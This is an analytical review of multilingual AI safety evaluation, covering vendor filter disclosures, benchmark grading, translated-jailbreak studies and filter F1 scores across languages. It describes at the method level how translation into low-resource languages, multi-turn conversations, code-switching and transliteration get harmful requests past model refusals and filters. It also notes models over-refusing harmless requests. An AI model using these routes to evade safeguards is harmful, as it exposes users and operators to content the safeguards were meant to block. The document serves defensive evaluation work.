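A document can report results in many languages without testing the defense in any of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that classify content according to a policy the customer writes. Its "Multilingual Performance" section reports results in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 80.2% in Bengali and 60.2% in Yoruba.

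These scores come from a professionally translated exam of general knowledge, on which the models were tested as chatbots. OpenAI notes twice that the exam does not directly assess how well the models classify content, which is their intended use. The results of the classification tests are not broken down by language. The larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test that counts an answer as correct only if the model applies every policy correctly. Its F1 scores on two public datasets were 82.9 and 79.3.

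The exam is relevant because a model that struggles with school subjects in Yoruba will probably struggle to recognize a threat in Yoruba too. But a good exam score in Bengali is weak evidence that the model recognizes threats in Bengali, because recognizing a threat takes more than understanding the language. OpenAI discloses this gap plainly, yet someone who skims the headings could easily conclude that the classifier has passed a test in 14 languages.

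Cisco has published F1 scores for its AI Defense filter in each of nine languages, using about 5,800 to 5,900 conversations per language. The scores range from 79.6 in Arabic to 86.0 in Portuguese. They are not comparable with other vendors' scores because Cisco tested its own product on a deliberately hostile mix of conversations. They do show that publishing results by language is practical for a commercial filter, and they give buyers, such as Arabic-speaking customers, a specific score to check for their language.

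### Benchmark grades

Vendor documents each describe one product, while AILuminate, from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, grades many chat systems on the same test. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, AILuminate has covered 109 models so far and is intended partly to inform purchasers.

The safety test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. This avoids the problem of a token fifty items in each extra language. Here is how MLCommons describes the language coverage:

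- The safety test is in English, French and Chinese.
- The jailbreak test is in English only, with Chinese and Hindi attacks in development.

A system can thus have a safety grade in French without having been tested against French jailbreaks. For now the damage is limited because the jailbreak test is a draft and MLCommons reports its results without naming the systems, so vendors cannot yet advertise such a grade.

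MLCommons lists Chinese among the safety test's languages but, on the same page, describes Chinese support as "in development". The published results are in English and French. MLCommons' *AILuminate Multimodal* refers to "limited Chinese" benchmarks, which may be the most accurate description. A buyer who needs Chinese should ask to see a Chinese grade.

The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of fewer than 0.1% violating responses, but the other grades are relative to a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference system, and "Fair" means more than one and a half times as many. Suppose MLCommons measures the reference system separately in each language, and it gives 10 violating responses per thousand in English and 30 in French. A system that gives 14 in English and 44 in French would be graded "Good" in both, although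 it is about three times as likely to give a violating response in French. Equal grades are therefore not evidence that a system is equally safe in both languages unless the reference system is too.

MLCommons is also building a test with text and images for Asia. Its *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes more than 7,000 prompts from four places, developed and checked by regional partners. Each English prompt has a translation into at least one local language, such as Hindi or Tamil for India. MLCommons aims to cover at least six regions and eleven regional dialects, with some examples written directly in those dialects. Until the test is finished and vendors submit their systems to it, a vendor with customers in Chennai can truthfully quote an AILuminate grade that involves no Tamil.

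### Commitments and legal rules

Governments and companies have begun to acknowledge the problem in general terms. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognize the need for stronger multilingual abilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This is useful as a statement of intent but much less useful to an auditor, who would need to know which languages count, how many test items each requires and what score is good enough. As the Forum describes the commitment, a company could honor it by working on evaluations in two new languages and still release a filter that nobody has tested in a third.

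China's national standard for generative AI, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, requires a provider's question bank to include at least some questions in every supported language. None of the vendor documents or benchmark grades above has an equivalent rule. AWS and Microsoft urge customers to test other languages but do not make it a condition of using the filter.

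The Chinese rule depends heavily on what counts as supporting a language. If the provider decides what counts, it could declare a chatbot Chinese-only and skip the English questions, even if the chatbot answers English prompts fluently. This could hide a serious weakness, such as the one Ying and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1's English answers. A rule based on the languages in which the system actually responds would be harder to avoid, but an assessor would have to find out which languages those are.

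## Experiments that put the same harmful requests in many languages

Leaving a language out of a test suite would matter little if defenses worked about as well in that language as in English. To check whether they do, researchers translate one set of harmful requests into several languages, give every version to the same models and compare the attack success rates. If the translations preserve the meaning of the requests, a difference in success rates between languages should be due to the language.

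A clumsy translation or a grading error can also produce a gap between languages. Most of these experiments are meant to test the model's own refusals, although a commercial service may also run filters that outsiders can't see.

### The first results, from 2023

The best-known set of requests is MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues built for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It has 315 requests, each in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. In a preliminary test, the average share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of text available in a language fell. Deng and colleagues also found that when users simply asked in their own language, harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

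*All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a larger set with about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. ChatGPT, PaLM-2, LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna were all much less safe in other languages than in English, and responses in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese were the least safe. Changing the prompt to help the models apply their English safety training cut the share of unsafe responses in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%, so part of the gap was easy to close. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that translation alone could get harmful requests past GPT-4's defenses.

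These results are still widely cited, but the models are long out of date and developers have had three years to respond.

### Repeating the test in 2026

Some newer evidence suggests that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages is now a much less effective attack than it was. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) gave seven commercial models 47 MultiJail requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, but the differences between languages were too small to rule out chance. With only 47 requests, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

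Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with a harmful response rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in 2023. The real improvement may be smaller than this comparison suggests. Deng and colleagues also ran a harder test that combined the requests with malicious instructions, and the 83.49% may come from that test.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project of Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, reran MultiJail on 13 models and collected 81,900 answers. It found that the gap had largely closed for the most capable models.

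Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used the same 315 requests and found, more surprisingly, that English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested. These configurations came from 16 models, most of them tested under several settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, for a total of 1.9 million answers.

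Two other experiments found that translating a harmful request can still get an unsafe answer. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests a model had handled safely in English, an average of 21.9% to 44.4% got an unsafe answer in translation, depending on the model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but gave 35 to the 375 translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

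| | Models | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Dunaiski | 7 | English and 4 African languages | Harmful answers mostly below 10% in every language |
| Lee and colleagues, MultiJail rerun | 13 | MultiJail's languages | Gap largely closed for frontier models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16, in 61 configurations | 10 | English least safe for 22 configurations |
| Migone | 10 | 79 | 21.9–44.4% of requests that were safe in English became unsafe |
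| Gaikwad | 1 | 6 | 0% unsafe in English, 9.3% in the others |

Gaikwad's result is small but hard to dismiss as luck. The published significance test overstates the certainty because the 375 translations are the same 75 requests in five languages, not 375 separate pieces of evidence. But even in Tagalog, the translated language with the fewest failures, five requests got an unsafe answer where the English version got a safe one, and none showed the reverse. If the two languages were equally risky, all five unsafe answers would be in Tagalog about one time in 32. The other four languages had seven or eight failures each, again with none in English.

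Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which is fair. It used one small model, machine translation and an automatic grader, and no Yoruba speaker checked the answers that the Yoruba figure is based on.

### The choice of models and languages

The 22 configurations that were weakest in English are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 results would predict. The reversal was large for Grok, whose attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. It matters less for DeepSeek, whose overall rate was only about 3%.

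Four settings of one model tend to behave alike, so counting each configuration separately could exaggerate a pattern. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models, nearly the same share as when they counted configurations.

They also ran a sample of XSafety, and English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. They take this as evidence that the reversal is not specific to MultiJail. However, this second group of 22 included eight GPT configurations that had not shown the reversal on MultiJail, and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. Technical errors had removed some Gemini configurations, but no GPT or Grok ones. The reversal is real enough, but a model that is weakest in English on one set of requests may not be on another, so a buyer shouldn't treat "safer outside English" as a fixed trait of a model.

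*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, tested open models and found that translated requests succeeded against Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals, but that Llama was most vulnerable in English. On one set of requests, attacks on Olmo succeeded 0% of the time in English and 13.7% of the time in translation, so an English-only test would have given Olmo a perfect score.

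The results depend as much on the choice of languages as on the choice of models. MultiJail includes Chinese and Italian, and even its low-resource languages, such as Bengali and Swahili, have many speakers. It has also been public since 2023, so developers could have used it to find and fix failures in those languages. Migone's 78 languages cover a much wider range. If defenses improved mainly in the languages that researchers test most, a rerun of MultiJail would show a closed gap while the gap in other languages stayed open.

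Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment as Migone's paper, gives more detail on the languages. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages (the latter include Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu) than in low-resource Indo-European ones. A language's usual word order made no meaningful difference. Migone is Welo Data's vice president of research and innovation, according to a press release for a technology conference (Welo Data, 2026). Because the company sells multilingual evaluation to AI developers, it benefits if the problem looks large, which is a reason to look closely at its methods.

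The amount of text available in a language only roughly predicts how a model will behave in it. Marx and Dunaiski report that Afrikaans and Swahili each make up about 0.0095% of a large collection of web pages. Yet in the longer conversations they tested, most models gave harmful answers in Afrikaans nearly as often as in English, while results in Swahili varied more. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch, which may help models understand it.

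### Plain requests and elaborate jailbreaks

Some experiments use plain requests of a sentence or two, while others wrap the request in a story, a role or some other trick. The two kinds can produce opposite results for the same language.

For the main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues wrote or collected 1,235 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety, and professional translators put them into Korean. A panel of three model judges checked each answer against up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content, with more serious questions counting for more. A refusal scored zero. The harm score is the average over all prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

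On the 565 prompts that don't refer to a particular country, 12 of 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English, meaning their answers were less harmful. The average drop across all 14 models was about 10 points, and for Mistral Large 3 it was 28. This is the opposite of what the 2023 experiments would suggest.

Lee and colleagues then stripped the tricks from all 1,235 prompts, left only the bare request and ran the experiment again. This time they counted how often the models complied. Compliance averaged 9.6%, and the difference between the languages shrank to about 0.9 percentage points. That small average hides a split:

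| | Change in compliance from English to Korean, plain requests |
|---|---|
| Five closed models (two Claude models, GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro) | 4.5 points lower |
| Five open models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3) | 6.0 points higher |

The remaining four models come from Korean developers. Two of them complied less often in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two hardly changed.

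The most likely explanation for the open models' results is that translation broke the jailbreaks. Red-teamers had refined the prompts over many rounds against American models in English. A translation can keep the request but lose the wording or pacing that made the prompt work. When the tricks were removed, the open models were easier to misuse in Korean than in English. The closed models were more cautious in Korean with or without the tricks.

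Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often as in English. But refusals don't fully explain the drop in harm. When Lee and colleagues looked only at answers that engaged with the request, 12 of the 14 models' answers were still significantly less harmful in Korean.

Lee and colleagues also tested transcreation. They took 670 prompts that mention specific places or institutions and made versions with American references and versions with Korean ones, each in both languages. Switching to Korean references lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, less than half the effect of switching language. A test suite that only translates prompts would miss the effect of changing the references.

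*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports a similar split for small open models. On a public set of jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B refused 27.8 percentage points more often in Bengali than in English, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 41.1 points more often. When Llama did answer, its answers scored 51 out of 100 for harm outside English, compared with 73 in English. The paper attributes this to the models following long role-play less competently in other languages, rather than to safer behavior. A limit on answer length also cut off more answers outside English, because many scripts take more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and cut-off answers tend to look less harmful.

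Gaikwad tested a version of the same Llama model without these jailbreaks and found it less safe in Bengali. Both results can be right, so a test suite made up entirely of polished English jailbreaks and their translations could overstate safety in Bengali. The paper recommends reporting results for plain and adversarial requests separately.

The number of messages can matter more than the language or the wording. Marx and Dunaiski also tested 55 conversations in which an attacker works toward a harmful goal over several messages. Between 52.7% and 83.6% of these conversations ended in harmful answers in English, and between 41.8% and 70.9% did in Swahili. Models that had looked safe with single messages in five languages were easy to misuse over several messages in all five languages. A suite with one message per request would not have revealed this in English either.

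### Bad translations and models that don't understand

A model can appear safe in a language because the requests in that language make no sense. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu produced harmful answers less often than those in English, but produced irrelevant or gibberish answers more often. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies.

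| | Machine-translated conversations | Conversations run by people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

People seem to have succeeded more often largely because they could respond to what the model wrote. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether these attacks succeed, but in their own results the English success rate rose by 15 points, more than the rates for isiZulu and isiXhosa, even though there was no translation to correct. Results also varied widely between individuals, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu, and only one person worked in Swahili.

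Their single-message test has a different weakness. To avoid bad translations, they translated each request back into English and kept only those that came back closest to the original. This made the translations more reliable, but it left only 47 of MultiJail's 315 requests, probably the simpler ones, so the sample is less representative.

Poor comprehension can also lower a model's refusal rate without making its answers more harmful. A model that misunderstands a dangerous request may ramble about something else, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but this drop alone does not show that the model was less safe. The paper warns that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension, and recommends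 publishing a comprehension rate next to every safety score. Poor comprehension does not explain every low harm score, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests well and had a low attack success rate in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

Gaikwad had the same problem and removed 25 requests for copyrighted text because of it. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so keeping these requests would have made Yoruba look safer for a reason unrelated to safety.

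Migone used 78 low-resource languages, so some bad translations were almost unavoidable. The riskiest languages are broadly the same across models, but Migone acknowledges that this shared ranking is confounded with how badly the translations failed. The differences between the models' rankings are better supported, because they held up under every control Migone applied.

### Counting only the requests that were safe in English

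Migone's figures of 21.9% to 44.4% differ from ordinary attack success rates because they exclude every request that already got an unsafe answer in English. Translation can't have caused those failures, so excluding them is a sensible way to isolate its effect, but this method can produce a high figure even when a model is equally safe in both languages.

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to a model in English and in Hausa, with these invented results:

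| | Unsafe in Hausa | Safe in Hausa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Safe in English | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The model gives 30 unsafe answers in each language, so neither is safer. But of the 70 requests it answers safely in English, it answers 20 unsafely in Hausa, a rate of 29%. This rate leaves out the 20 requests it answers unsafely in English but safely in Hausa. Calculated from Hausa to English, the rate is also 29%.

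Some of the changes between safe and unsafe answers across languages are due to chance. Models pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more between repeats in low-resource languages than in English. A tester could measure the effect of chance by sending every English request twice and counting how many safe answers become unsafe the second time.

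Real results suggest that the invented example is plausible. Welo Data also reports ordinary unsafe rates for its ten models. From English to the low-resource languages, the rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in some models, by about 15 in others, and by 6 to 9 in a third group. It rose by less than 6 points in a group that had high unsafe rates in every language. If this is the same experiment as Migone's, a model whose overall rate hardly changed still responded unsafely in another language to at least 21.9% of the requests it had handled safely in English. That is possible only if the model also responded safely to many requests it had handled unsafely in English, or if it had handled few requests safely in English.

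The measure is useful for estimating how often an attacker whose request fails in English can succeed by translating it and trying again. In the example, an attacker who tries both languages gets 50 of the 100 requests answered, compared with 30 in either language alone, though asking again in English might have achieved some of that gain. The measure is misleading if read as the difference in safety between two languages.

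The rate is also a poor basis for ranking models. Migone calculated it from the same answers in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. Even with one agreed calculation, the rate would compare models on different requests, because it covers only those that each model handles safely in English. That could be 95 of 100 requests for one model, including the hard ones, and only 60 for another.

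An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the grader defines an unsafe answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for an attack that uses low-resource languages, tested with 50 requests on each of three models. One grader, which looks for typical refusal phrases, counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. A second grader, a model trained for the task, counted 94, and a third counted only 4. Among eight attacks, this one ranked first under two graders and last under the third.

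In the same paper, 31 of the 50 answers from Vicuna, one of the models tested, only translated the request back into English. Such an answer gives the attacker nothing, but a grader that looks for refusals counts it as a successful attack because it doesn't contain one. This problem mostly affects tests in languages other than English, since an English request needs no translation.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

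Zhang and colleagues tried to untangle these influences with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to distinguish a strong student with a hard paper from a weak student with an easy one. In their version, the models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

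The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers get closer and closer to 100%. The other symbols stand for:

- *θ*, the general safety of the model.
- *δ*, how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English.
- *β*, the difficulty of the request in English. A difficult request is one that models often fail to handle safely.
- *γ*, the difficulty that the language adds to every request.
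- *τ*, the extra difficulty of this request in this language, after allowing for everything else. Zhang and colleagues call it the cross-lingual safety gap.
- *α*, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero by definition, so an invented model with *θ* = 3 has a probability of σ(3), or about 95%, of responding safely to a request with *β* = 0 and *α* = 1. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.5, the probability falls to 92%. If this request also has a gap of 1 in Swahili, perhaps because of an odd translation, it falls to 82%. An ordinary attack success rate would show only the combined drop from 95% to 82%. If the developer had also made the model unusually cautious in Swahili, with *δ* = 1.5, the probability would return to 95% and the rate would show no problem.

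If every request does worse in Swahili, the data alone aren't enough to tell whether the language is harder overall or each request is harder in it. To give the calculation a reference point, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests whose results were most consistent across languages and assumed that their gaps were close to zero.

The selection of those 40 requests is the weakest part of the method. In simulations, the selection procedure worked very well when some requests were harder in other languages and an equal number were easier. When half were harder and none were easier, it picked more unsuitable requests than a random draw did. Under conditions modeled on the real data, it did better than chance, but up to 27% of the requests it chose were unsuitable.

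In the real data, the gap for a single request was larger than the general effect of its language for 44% of requests in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons tended to have larger gaps than requests about discrimination. A test suite with only a few Javanese items could therefore give very different results depending on which items it included.

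Zhang and colleagues also tested the model's predictions by hiding all the results for one language. The model predicted them from the rest with a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.834 for an unfamiliar family of models, below the 0.863 from simply looking up how other models had done on the same request in the same language.

#### Checking the translations

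Bad translations explained little of the gaps, accounting for only about 1% of the variation. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 315 translations in their language, 945 in total, and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems. The errors did have a large effect on particular items. Six of the requests with the most extreme gaps had severe mistranslations, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car".

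Some requests had extreme gaps despite a perfect translation. The native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or US social security numbers. Better translation alone would not fix such requests.

Large gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, but no native speakers rated the translations into those languages. For both languages, the finding that translation matters little depends on automatic quality scores.

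A separate problem, which affects every language, is that some of the requests appear to be harmless. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 requests were, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One of the 45 is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refuses to answer it gets the same credit as a model that refuses to help a thief.

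#### Checking for incomprehension

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok looked safer in Bengali than in English because it did not understand Bengali. They had another model separate Grok's real responses from answers that showed incomprehension, which made up only 2.2% of the total. Correcting for those answers changed the attack success rates by less than one percentage point, and Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in the low-resource languages.

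They also read 300 requests and answers from configurations that were weakest in English. The English answers complied in detail, while the low-resource ones were short refusals, so the reversal is hard to explain as confusion, at least in MultiJail's languages. This evidence doesn't cover isiXhosa or isiZulu, where Marx and Dunaiski saw more gibberish. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for what inside the models causes the reversal.

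### Requests that mix languages

All these experiments keep each request in one language, as most safety benchmarks do, but the available results suggest that mixing languages within a request can weaken refusals further. CSRT, a test of code-switched requests, produced 46.7% more successful attacks than requests in English, according to *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026). Marx and Dunaiski cite an earlier experiment in which requests that blended several languages got harmful answers 67% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 40% from GPT-4. Both models are as outdated as those in the first MultiJail tests.

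*Minionese* is a benchmark that compares code-switching (mixing languages within a request) with other changes to a request, including ordinary translation and transliteration, which means writing a language in a different script. It covers 18 languages in four groups, based on how much text each language has. Each type of change produced its own pattern of failures. Code-switching still drew harmful answers in the group with the least text, where models might be expected to be too confused to give them. The effect of transliteration depended on the script. A defense that passes a test in standard written Hindi could therefore still fail when people type Hindi in Latin letters or mix it with English.

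*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* recommends that testers who mix languages within a request record the language of each part and how much text they translated. It points out that two requests can contain the same two languages but divide them differently, and that the model may treat the two versions differently. The amount of translated text can also vary. In the paper's Chinese material, one part of the request averaged 14.3 translated characters and the other 5.3, so a difference in refusals might come from how much of the request changed language.

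## Experiments on safety filters outside English

A safety filter may have to screen every message, so developers often keep it small and fast. Several of the filters in this section have less than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and most have 12 billion or fewer. Such a filter may handle Tamil badly even if the model it protects answers Tamil fluently. The filter's training is also narrower. Mustafa and Wu point out that models learn languages from the vast text collections used in their initial training, but that later safety training is mostly in English, and the datasets behind tools meant to fix this imbalance often share it. The filter can therefore miss a harmful request in Tamil that the model is able to answer.

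The African-language benchmark *UbuntuGuard* tests an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, and two filters, Llama Guard 3 and NeMoGuard. The filters' developers started from the same base model as the chat model (Bansal and Mishra, *CREST*, 2025), so the comparison is fairly direct. The chat model's F1 was 96.2 in English and 69.7 in African languages. Llama Guard's fell from 50.2 to 37.6, and NeMoGuard's from 36.9 to 1.4.

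Separately, the filters score low in English because each checks for a fixed list of harms, while the test measures whether an answer breaks custom rules. Outside English, the chat model and Llama Guard both kept about three-quarters of their English scores, while NeMoGuard kept almost nothing. All three have the same size and base model, so the filters' training more likely explains this difference. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, while NeMoGuard comes from Aegis 2.0, a project whose training data is in English.

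### Thirteen filters in Singapore's languages

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *RabakBench*, tested five commercial services and eight open models on 1,341 messages in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and on translations of the same messages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. These are the F1 scores of six of the filters:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
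| WildGuard | 78.89 | 68.82 | 39.04 | 2.32 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.70 | 73.62 | 70.75 | 53.86 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50 | 0.59 | 18.49 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.00 | 68.20 | 63.18 | 6.86 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.37 | 67.95 | 74.30 | 73.56 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.53 | 54.20 | 65.92 | 73.77 |

About 77% of the messages are harmful, or roughly 1,030 in each language. A score of 2.32 therefore means that WildGuard caught about a dozen of the harmful Tamil messages, and 0.59 means that the AWS filter caught three or four of the Chinese ones. (The text of the paper gives 0.06 for Chinese, but the results table has 0.59.)

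Although the WildGuard filter was trained on English data, it kept most of its score in Chinese. A test suite covering only English and Chinese would have made it seem to work well in other languages.

#### Which AWS filter this was

Whether the AWS scores indicate a defect depends on which languages AWS claimed to support at the time. AWS added French and Spanish in December 2024 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024). When Chua and colleagues checked the documentation on May 7, 2025, the only supported languages were English, French and Spanish, and they note in a footnote that the low scores are not surprising. AWS introduced the Standard tier, which supports up to 60 languages, on June 24 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025).

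The paper does not name the tier it tested, but the dates and the footnote indicate that the scores very probably come from the one AWS now sells as Classic. If so, AWS had disclosed that Chinese, Malay and Tamil were unsupported. This was still dangerous for customers who had missed the notice. The filter left nearly all the harmful Chinese messages unflagged, as it would have left harmless ones, so an application that relied on it would have received no sign that the filter was failing.

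AWS now lists Simplified Chinese as tuned and tested under the Standard tier, and Malay and Tamil as only tested. To use that tier, customers must opt in to cross-region inference, which lets AWS process requests in more than one of its regions. A company that has to keep its data in one region may therefore be limited to the Classic tier. The scores above don't apply to the Standard tier.

#### How far to trust the scores

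The Tamil translations are poor. Two annotators rated them 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.83 for Chinese and 4.09 for Malay. Much Singlish slang has no Tamil equivalent. But bad translation can't be the main reason WildGuard scored 2.32 on the Tamil text. Model Armor and Llama Guard 4 both scored above 73 on the same text, so enough of the harmful meaning remained for a filter to recognize it.

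OpenAI's result of 6.86 may be easier to improve. Its service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each type of harm, and Chua and colleagues counted a message as flagged at 0.5 or above. A customer who set a lower threshold might catch more Tamil attacks but also get more false alarms.

The way the researchers collected the messages could also have hidden part of the language gap. Some messages came from online forums. For others, one AI model kept writing Singlish messages until a filter misjudged one, and a second model checked whether the filter was wrong. The main target was LionGuard, a filter made for Singapore, but the researchers also ran these attacks against the OpenAI, AWS and Azure filters and Llama Guard 3. The targeted filters probably did worse in Singlish than they would on ordinary messages, and a translation can lose the wording that fooled them. This may partly explain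 why Azure did better in Chinese than in Singlish. WildGuard was not a target, which may have helped it get the top Singlish score.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a rival benchmark for Southeast Asia, argues that RabakBench's forum messages mostly reflect people talking to each other, not to an AI model, though Chua and colleagues rewrote many of them as instructions, for example by asking for five more statements in the same tone. The objection matters more for comparing filters than for comparing languages. PolyGuard's F1 for Singlish insults was 1.9, probably because its list of harms has no category for plain rudeness, which would lower its score in any language.

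Vendors' lists of tested languages were a poor guide to these results. Neither Google nor Microsoft lists Malay or Tamil, yet Google's Model Armor did better in both than in Chinese, which Google does list. Microsoft's Azure also did well in Malay.

### Conversations in ten African languages

UbuntuGuard builds on a project in which 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-5, not the experts, turned each question into five to eight safety rules for how an AI model should respond in the expert's country. Two other models then wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules.

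The researchers translated the rules and conversations into African languages with Google Translate, then discarded any pair in which either part scored below 70% on an automatic quality check. They chose this threshold with the help of four native speakers, who each read 20 samples. Tumbuka went untested because its translations scored close to zero. The other ten languages have 2,307 test conversations in total, ranging from 39 in Nyanja to 435 in Swahili.

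| Filter | All in English | African conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Each question produced one conversation that kept to the rules and one that didn't. If about half of the test conversations break the rules, a filter that flagged every one of them would have an F1 of about 67. With everything in an African language, CultureGuard only matches that, and three of the other filters fall below it. (A filter that rarely raises false alarms can also score below 67, so a low score doesn't mean that its verdicts are random.)

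OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss-safeguard gives no classification scores by language, a gap these results partly fill. The smaller model performs fairly well on conversations in African languages if the rules stay in English. Translating the rules as well lowered its score by less than seven points, but lowered the larger model's by almost thirty. DynaGuard did better with translated rules. A company that writes its own rules for a filter therefore needs to test the effect of the rules' language as well as the messages' language.

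Training a model as a safety filter sometimes weakens its performance in languages other than English, but not always. When everything was in an African language, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored about three points higher than the general-purpose model it was trained from, while the 120b version scored about thirteen points lower than the model it was trained from.

Error rates also varied a lot by language. When both the rules and the conversations were translated, the filters and general-purpose models in the language breakdown misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is very rough because it comes from only 39 conversations.

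### Filters built for many languages

Some developers have tried to solve the problem by training filters in many languages from the start. These filters score well on average but often do much worse in their weakest languages, and most of the languages the developers claim to cover have no published score.

#### PolyGuard

PolyGuard's training data consists of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, a mix of real conversations with AI models and human-checked machine translations of an English dataset. The developers' own test set, PolyGuardPrompts, covers the same languages and draws on the same English dataset. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard has an average F1 of 87.1 on this test set.

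PolyGuard did much worse on tests that other people built. On RabakBench, the smallest version scored 67.5 in Singlish, and its overall average of 51.6 implies an average of about 46 across Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Of those three, only Chinese is among PolyGuard's 17 languages. On UbuntuGuard, the larger version was the only filter in the table that did worst in English, where it also missed the most violations. Developers who add languages to a filter therefore have to keep testing it in English.

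#### Qwen3Guard

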